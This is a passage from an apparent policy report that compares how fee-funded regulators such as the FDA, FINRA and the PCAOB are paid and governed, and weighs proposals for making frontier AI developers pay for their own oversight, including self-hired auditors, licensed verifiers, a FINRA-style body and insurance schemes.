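The gap between America and Europe has since narrowed, because fees' share of the FDA's human drug budget rose to 73 percent in fiscal 2026. The European Medicines Agency still gets the large majority of its budget from fees, which supplied only 20 percent in 1995 but 75 percent by 2010. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) raised its charges in April 2025 to cover higher costs.

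Among the five regulators that disclosed an approval rate, those with larger fee shares tended to have higher rates. The correlation is 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match, but with only five cases, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in five. Across all six regulators, fee share had almost no correlation with the use of faster routes (−0.04). The FDA used these routes most and had the second-lowest fee share.

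The approval rates are also hard to compare. Many of the FDA's refusals end only a first round of review. In Europe, companies often withdraw an application when they expect a refusal, and a withdrawn application may never count as a decision. The FDA's 69 percent also covers only its drug center, while its biologics center approved 29 percent.

A regulator's fee share does not predict how closely it checks the evidence either. The FDA and the Japanese agency routinely obtain data on each patient in a trial. The other four, which include the regulators with the highest and lowest fee shares, rely mostly on companies' summaries. Demasi did not compare how often approved drugs later harmed patients in the six places, and the safety studies that the article cites are all American, so there is no good evidence that patients fare worse where companies pay more.

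The larger difference is how governments set the fees. European fees come from a regulation adopted by the European Parliament and the member states. A new version took effect in January 2025 and has no expiry date. A separate law gives the agency 210 days to assess a medicine, not counting time the company spends answering questions. In Britain, ministers set the MHRA's fees through regulations they put before Parliament. Companies can comment and lobby in both places, but neither regulator's income depends on their agreement, and neither negotiates a commitment letter with them.

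Courtney Davis, a sociologist at King's College London, told Demasi that the American system is "the worst kind of arrangement" because companies help to choose the goals by which the FDA is judged. Davis would prefer taxes or a levy on drug companies. Donald Light, another sociologist, objects to any industry funding and calls the Australian agency's dependence on fees a fundamental conflict of interest. The Australian agency replied that legislation prescribes all its fees. That would stop individual companies from bargaining over what they pay, but it does not address Light's worry that officials come to see companies as customers.

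Britain's MHRA once faced something like competition for customers. In 2005, a company could choose which European country's agency would lead the assessment of many medicines, and the lead agency collected a larger fee than the others. A House of Commons committee warned that year that the MHRA might lose sight of public health "as it seeks to win fee income from the companies". The MHRA left this system with Brexit. It still has some reason, unrelated to its fees, to be quick and accommodating, because a company can delay launching a drug in Britain, which is a smaller market than the European Union.

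### Private bodies that police brokers and auditors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some people see as a model for overseeing AI, is a private self-regulatory organization. It writes and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it, under the supervision of the SEC. FINRA gets no tax money. It charges firms according to their income, the number of brokers they employ and the volume of their trades. It also earns money from services such as registering brokers, from investments and from fines. It does not count on fines when it plans its operating budget, so that it has no reason to fine firms for revenue.

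Nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA. Firms cannot switch to a competing regulator, but they have influence within FINRA because they elect several of its industry governors. Its by-laws require more governors from outside the industry than from within it. FINRA proposes its own fees and rules, and the SEC can block them.

FINRA can impose severe penalties. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time, for misleading customers and other failures. But it has also missed very large frauds, including Allen Stanford's sale of about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through a FINRA member firm. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that its staff had missed several chances to investigate, despite warnings from at least five sources. SEC staff had suspected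 the same fraud since 1997, yet the SEC did not sue Stanford until 2009. Brokers do not elect the SEC's commissioners, and Congress controls its budget, so a regulator can fail in this way without being controlled by industry.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is also private, but the firms it oversees have much less say in how it is run. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. The SEC appoints its five members, and exactly two of them must be or have been certified public accountants.

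The PCAOB gets most of its money from audit firms' clients rather than from the firms it inspects. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, public companies owe $280.3 million for 2026 and brokers owe $25.7 million. An auditor may not give a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's fee is overdue, so the fee is very hard to avoid. An audit firm that resents a harsh inspection has no large fee to withhold. The companies that pay might prefer cheaper and less demanding audits, but their investors gain from reliable ones.

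The SEC has much more power over the PCAOB than the payers do. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes how each year the SEC gives the board guidance, reviews a draft budget, returns it with changes and votes on the final version. For 2026 it approved $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the fee by almost a fifth. The PCAOB expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817. CFO Dive (2026) reported that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and other members' pay by 42 percent.

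Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called this oversight "a crucial check" on the board's authority and compared the fee to a tax on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Companies gained from the lower fee but could not have lowered it themselves. As at the NRC, the law makes companies pay, and officials above the regulator decide how much it may spend.

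Even a federal deficit law applies to this private money. The PCAOB must hold back 5.7 percent of its 2026 budget:

$362.1 million × 0.057 = $20.6 million

The regulator held back $22.8 million in 2025, which it can spend in 2026. The difference of $2.2 million reduces the 2026 fee. Taxpayers save nothing, because the fee does not come from taxes.

The PCAOB's best-known scandal arose from hiring rather than fees. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In January 2018 prosecutors charged six people over the leaks. The PCAOB has since punished KPMG's international network heavily. In 2024 it fined the Dutch firm $25 million for widespread cheating on training tests, its largest penalty up to that time. Comparing total fines would not settle which design works better, because a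 few large penalties do not show how strict either body is in ordinary cases, and brokers and auditors break different rules.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Commission supervises very large online platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, under the Digital Services Act, and recovers the cost through an annual fee based on each platform's average monthly users in the EU. Insurance Journal (2025) gives the rate as 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income, but this is a maximum. A company with a net income of €20 billion would owe at most €10 million, and one that made a loss would owe nothing, however many users it had. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

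Meta and TikTok sued over their 2023 fees, arguing that the Commission's method was flawed and made them pay too much. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set those fees. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Digital Services Act* (2025), the fault was in the legal form. The Commission had attached its method for counting users to its decisions on individual companies, but should have put it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

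The judges found no error in the companies' duty to pay. They left the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. If neither side appealed, that period ended in November 2026. Tar and Newman (2025) pointed out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the court did not decide whether it was fair to count users with data from outside firms.

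In this case, the companies successfully challenged how the Commission calculated the fee, but they could not use the lawsuit to cut off its money or to bargain over how strictly it supervised them. Since only a small number of very large platforms pay, the fee would have been a much weaker source of funding if the court had ordered refunds while the Commission rewrote its method.

### The terms compared

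The table also covers the American nuclear and drug regulators. Its fourth column includes only ways for a payer to stay in business under a different regulator, because any payer can escape by closing or leaving the market.

| Regulator | Who sets the fee | Does it expire? | Can payers change regulator? | What payers get in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | The NRC, to match a budget set by Congress | No | No | Nothing negotiated, though the law and an executive order impose deadlines and fee caps |
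| FDA, new drugs | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | Every five years | No | Goal dates and other promises in the commitment letter |
| OTS, until 2011 | OTS | No | Yes, by changing charter | No formal promises |
| European Medicines Agency | EU legislation | No | No, for medicines that need its approval | Time limits set by law |
| MHRA | Ministers, through regulations | No | No, since Brexit | Time limits for reviews, not negotiated as a condition of the fee |
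| FINRA | FINRA, under SEC supervision | No | No, for nearly all firms | Votes for some governors |
| PCAOB | The PCAOB, with SEC approval each year | No | No | No formal promises |
| European Commission, large platforms | The Commission, within limits set by law | No | No | No formal promises |

Eight regulators are too few to isolate the effect of any one of these terms. Even four features with two settings each would give 16 combinations, and the table covers just a few. Only the FDA's fee expires, so anything else unique to the FDA could be mistaken for an effect of renewal. Only OTS let its payers leave, but it also relied on one lender for about an eighth of its revenue, answered to no appropriations committee, and supervised mortgage lenders during a housing boom.

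Governments tend to charge fees to industries that are profitable and organized enough to pay, and such industries are also good at lobbying. A regulator could therefore collect high fees and make lenient decisions without the fees causing the leniency. None of these comparisons includes a fully tax-funded regulator that does the same work under the same laws.

Changes within a single agency's jurisdiction would be more informative. When Congress abolished OTS, the Comptroller's office, which is also funded by fees, took over most of the thrifts that OTS had supervised in July 2011. If those thrifts then faced stricter supervision, the cause might be the loss of a rival regulator, different leaders, or the new rules Congress passed after the crisis, but it could not be a switch from fees to taxes.

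## Proposals that AI developers pay for their oversight

Most American proposals for overseeing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would have the industry pay. They differ on who should set the amount and who should choose the examiner. The plan furthest along in December 2026 lets each developer hire its own auditor, which neither reactor owners nor drug companies can do.

### Developers that hire their own examiners

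On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and have a board committee read the results. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation for now.

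In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that hires its own auditor can usually also replace it, so this arrangement gives payers more influence than NRC or FDA fees do. It is closer to the choice of supervisor that American savings banks once had.

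A related proposal would let developers choose their own examiners, but only from those the government has licensed. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". The government sets the safety outcomes it wants, and private examiners compete to certify that developers meet them. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that rules written in advance cannot keep up with the technology.

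Legislators have taken up parts of the idea. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list the main laws and bills:

- Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028.
- Connecticut has set up a pilot program with up to five approved verifiers.
- A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require licensed verifiers to assess very large developers every six months.

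They also list California's SB 813 as a law enacted in September 2026 that lets verifiers seek official recognition but does not require developers to use one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead describes SB 813 as a failed bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits.

That essay, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under such schemes, which gives a verifier that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank denied the top rating by one agency could go to another.

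Supporters of the scheme usually reply that a lenient verifier would lose its license. An Ohio bill, for example, would let the state revoke a license if the verifier's independence were compromised. But officials would first have to notice the leniency, which takes much of the expertise that supporters assume officials lack.

### A private regulator modeled on FINRA

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered a more formal arrangement. Export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily in June, and OpenAI had changed one of its own at the government's request. Both companies called these measures excessive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as the brokers' regulator FINRA does. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted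 Bloomberg story, reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that its funding was unclear.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan on July 14. He wanted the industry to pay for the oversight body's experts and computing power, and the federal government to supervise the body. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

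OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create their own standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described the body as a replacement for the federal oversight the labs had first wanted. The accord that the White House signed the next day relies on auditors and company boards instead of a FINRA-style regulator. The administration has not publicly adopted Bessent's plan.

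*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join an oversight body. Only a handful of models had reached that level by July. The body would write rules, test models and audit developers throughout a model's life. It would set its own budget, which a government supervisor would have to approve.

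Thomas would fund oversight through a levy on companies that supply computing power, rather than charging developers directly. The suppliers would pass the cost on to their many customers, so no single developer would pay enough to have much leverage. Google both supplies computing power and develops models, so the separation between developers and the companies paying the levy would not be complete.

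The law would also set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, as a share of spending on computing. A minimum would protect the body from the kind of budget cut Congress threatened at the NRC in 1998, unless Congress changed the law. But a levy tied to spending can make a regulator reluctant to slow the industry. If the levy were already at its maximum rate, stopping a large training run would reduce the body's income. The NRC avoids this problem because the total it collects is fixed.

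### A fund that chooses and pays the examiner

Under a pooled fund, developers still pay for private assessors but don't choose them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and select and pay the assessors, who would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

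The proposal's weakness is that companies could stop contributing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would start the fund, but the proposal would not legally require companies to pay. Voluntary funding can be partly protected, as it is for Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and cannot take it back. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust to continue, as Kalkar and colleagues point out.

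The proposal calls for Congress to make payment compulsory. A fund administrator, separate from the body that licenses verifiers, would collect fees from developers based on the expected work and pay verifiers in stages for each evaluation, whatever the result. Verifiers would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A developer could object to a verifier with a documented conflict of interest but could not choose a more lenient one. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original verifier could block.

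Kalkar and colleagues cite the drug fee law as a model because companies pay for the review while the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. That description is fair for a single application, but drug companies also negotiate the fee program's goals, which conflicts with the paper's principle that payers should not control evaluations. The paper's plan for a public body to approve the budget and fees is closer to another example it cites, the SEC's supervision of the auditors' regulator, the PCAOB.

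### Government agencies and insurers

Congress could instead charge developers fees to fund a government agency, as it does with nuclear and drug companies. Thomas concedes that such an agency could in theory have every advantage of a private body, including industry funding, freedom from the civil service pay scale and faster rulemaking. But Thomas argues that Congress has never given all of these features to a government regulator, while it has repeatedly given them all to private ones.

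Trout (2024) proposes requiring developers above a certain size to join a public insurance program and pay a fee for each training run, set according to the risk. It recommends measuring risk by effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A developer would pay more for a more dangerous project, unlike a reactor owner, whose annual fee is the same whatever its safety record.

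AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. A private insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged a developer's risks, so it has a reason to be careful that an auditor paid by the developer lacks. A blog post from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, adds that an insurer can gain more from prevention than any one customer can. For example, fireproofing a house also protects its neighbors, so a company that insures the whole street benefits more than the home's owner.

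The table sorts the proposals by the three choices that matter most for influence.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each developer | The developer and its auditor | The developer |
| Licensed verifiers | Each developer | The developer and its verifier | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Hassabis's standards body | The AI industry | Not settled | The body |
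| FINRA-style body (Thomas) | Suppliers of computing power | The body, within legal limits and with government approval | The body, using its own staff |
| Voluntary fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Leading developers | A fixed share of AI investment | The fund |
| Compulsory fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Developers, and later companies that use AI | The fund, with approval from a public body | The fund |
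| Public insurance (Trout) | Developers, per training run | A formula based on risk | The government program |
| Private insurance (AI Frontiers) | Developers | Insurers | The insurer |

Private insurance also has problems. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that insurers cannot price the risk because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still have no good way to verify their customers' precautions.

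An insurer also has little reason to worry about losses beyond what it must pay. If a policy covers damage up to $10 billion and a disaster would cause $200 billion, the insurer would bear 5 percent of the loss and limit its spending on prevention accordingly. Having money at stake does not guarantee action either, as the FDIC's slowness at Washington Mutual showed. Insurance might work well for ordinary harms, such as faulty medical advice, but it is a poor substitute for an examiner where the worst outcomes would bankrupt the insurer.

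### Capture by the largest developers

Critics of a FINRA-style body fear that the biggest labs would run it. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that even a board with a majority of public members can come to favor industry as those members' interests change. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

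Thomas relies on the board's design to prevent this. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and a new independent member would need support from both groups. Developers would elect their representatives together instead of getting one seat each, which would make it harder for a single company to push rules that hurt its rivals. The government supervisor would decide which companies must join, because if the body decided, established labs could set the criteria to suit themselves. The supervisor could also write a rule if the body failed to.

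Rivalry might also help, because each lab wants the others to face close scrutiny, so at least one member will usually favor enforcing any given rule. But this check fails when a rule burdens all of them, such as a long wait before release. The labs then have the same interest, and five companies can coordinate more easily than hundreds.

Developers' influence over which risks a regulator addresses may be harder to prevent than lenient decisions. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms from AI in workplaces and public services. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only against an imminent catastrophe, such as an attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The public may also want officials to deal with the worst dangers first, so a focus on catastrophe is not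 in itself a sign of capture. It would be more worrying if developers had chosen that focus to avoid other rules, but the draft bill alone is not enough to show that they did.

As a partial remedy, the Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only money from outside the industry pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", while the labs could pay for shared testing equipment. The NRC's budget is already split in a similar way, with taxpayers funding its new rules for advanced reactors.

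### Constitutional limits

American courts restrict how much power Congress can give to a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private regulator's rules cannot take effect until a government agency approves them. Some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit the rules, according to Thomas. A body that only the labs controlled could therefore publish standards but not make them binding.

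The usual answer is to give a government supervisor the final say, as the SEC has over FINRA. But the supervisor could itself come under political pressure, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas sees the private board as the main protection against this, since only the board could remove its own members. The supervisor would still have considerable power over the board because it would approve the budget, as the SEC's recent cuts at the PCAOB show. Thomas's proposed legal minimum for the levy would limit such cuts.

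A compulsory charge also needs a law. Thomas suggests that the president could immediately sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national security. Until Congress acted, that body would depend on companies that were free to leave.

### Illustration: five developers and a $500 million budget

The NRC can easily absorb the loss of one reactor's fee, but an AI regulator might have only a few payers, so losing one could matter a great deal. In this invented example, five developers share a yearly budget of $500 million according to how much computing power each uses for training. Developer A then stops frontier work. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

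| Developer | Share of computing power | Fee with five payers | Fee after A stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 175 | 0 |
| B | 25% | 125 | 192 |
| C | 20% | 100 | 154 |
| D | 12% | 60 | 92 |
| E | 8% | 40 | 62 |
| Total | 100% | 500 | 500 |

The regulator still collects $500 million, so it could order A to stop a dangerous project without losing money. The other four pay

1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54 times as much as before.

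By comparison, when one of 95 reactors closes, the others' bills go up by about 1 percent. Four companies facing a 54 percent increase would have good reason to ask Congress for a smaller budget, even though the regulator, no longer overseeing A's work, could give them more attention. The increase probably would not drive them out of the business. A fee of $62 million is only 0.3 percent of a company's capital spending even at $19 billion, the bottom of Koivula and Tlaie's range.

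A cap like the one on reactor fees, which is now about 18 percent above the current fee, would cause trouble here. If the four remaining developers could pay at most 18 percent more than before, the regulator would collect

$325 million × 1.18 = $383.5 million

and be $116.5 million short. A reserve of 14 weeks' costs, the most the FDA may currently hold, would be about $135 million. That would cover the gap for one year, after which Congress would have to raise the cap or the regulator would have to shrink.

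Now suppose that the fee expires every five years and that renewal depends in practice on the developers' support. If A is still in business and a strict decision leads it to oppose renewal, the chance of renewal might fall from 95 to 85 percent. The decision then costs the regulator an expected

0.10 × $500 million = $50 million a year.

Under the compulsory formula it costs nothing. If A has already left, the other four developers could refuse to pay more than their old fees, which total $325 million. The regulator would then have to cut its budget by 35 percent or offer them something, such as shorter reviews, in return for higher fees.

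The small number of payers makes the drug-fee model a much worse fit for AI, because one company could put the whole program at risk. The nuclear model's compulsory fees fit better, provided that the law does not copy the cap on them. A levy on computing power would reduce the risk further by bringing in more payers.

### Releases every two months

Leading labs average about two months between model releases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A standard drug review takes ten months after the FDA accepts the application, and in that time a lab might release five more models. The FRONTIER AI Act's assessments would take place every six months, or about once every three releases.

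The drug program's five-year commitments are poorly suited to this pace. A lab releasing a model every two months would put out about 30 before the regulator could renegotiate its deadlines. The NRC's approach suits AI better because it recalculates its fees every year and inspects plants for as long as they operate. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that a certificate issued on one date means little for a system that changes afterwards. Fees should therefore also pay for checks after release, which drug fees did not cover at first.

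A flat yearly charge, like the annual fee for reactors or the FDA's program fee, would be simpler and bring in steadier income than hourly billing, which the NRC uses for applications. With hourly billing, income would vary with each lab's release schedule, and a developer could dispute every invoice while its next model was waiting.

The 30-day review in Hassabis's plan creates a different risk, because FDA approvals bunch just before deadlines and almost every decision in a 30-day review would be made close to the deadline. An AI regulator would need the power to extend a review when it found something it did not understand, and enough staff to avoid using that power routinely.

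### Pay and the supply of experts

Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. The FDA budgeted $380,675 for each new drug review post in fiscal 2025. A $500 million budget would pay for about 1,300 of these FDA posts, but at most 500 engineers at $1 million each, with nothing left for the computers they would need.

Both precedents fit less well on pay. Fees can supply the money, but they do not exempt an agency from government pay limits, and Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million. The drug design is slightly better than the nuclear one because its fee formula includes money for recruiting and keeping scientists. A private body has more freedom over pay, though a supervisor can take that freedom away, as when the SEC cut PCAOB board members' salaries in 2026.

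Higher pay would not quickly solve the shortage of qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of them who share friends, workplaces and beliefs about AI risk with staff at the labs. Cultural capture seems most likely in this setting, whoever pays for the oversight. Koivula and Tlaie note that some experts who leave a lab keep shares they cannot sell for a time, and would profit if the lab did well. Kalkar's team would bar anyone with shares in a company from evaluating it, which is sensible but would shrink the pool further. Their proposed fund would set aside money to train new evaluators, and this may be the best long-term use of developers' fees.

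### Knowledge inside the labs

Labs currently decide what outside evaluators may see, usually for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators in their offices with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the evaluators' findings have already begun.

These evaluators somewhat resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, but a reactor owner cannot send the inspectors away or decide what they publish. The nuclear design therefore fits AI oversight well in this respect if the law gives the evaluators a similar right of access.

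A different advantage of the drug design is that hiding data usually hurts the company, because it cannot sell a drug until it has given the FDA enough evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, under which a verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and the developer could not count that as a pass. This would work only if a regulator could delay a release because of such a report. In their scheme, regulators and courts would make that decision, not the verifier.

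The FDA also knows what good evidence looks like, because scientists have spent decades working out how to run drug trials. There is no comparable agreement on how to test a frontier model. A well-funded AI regulator with full access could still miss a dangerous capability because nobody had yet devised a test for it, so its early fees would have to pay for research on testing as well as the tests themselves. A law that let developers restrict their fees to reviews of their own models, as drug companies' fees were once restricted to reviewing applications, would leave that research to taxpayers or the developers themselves.
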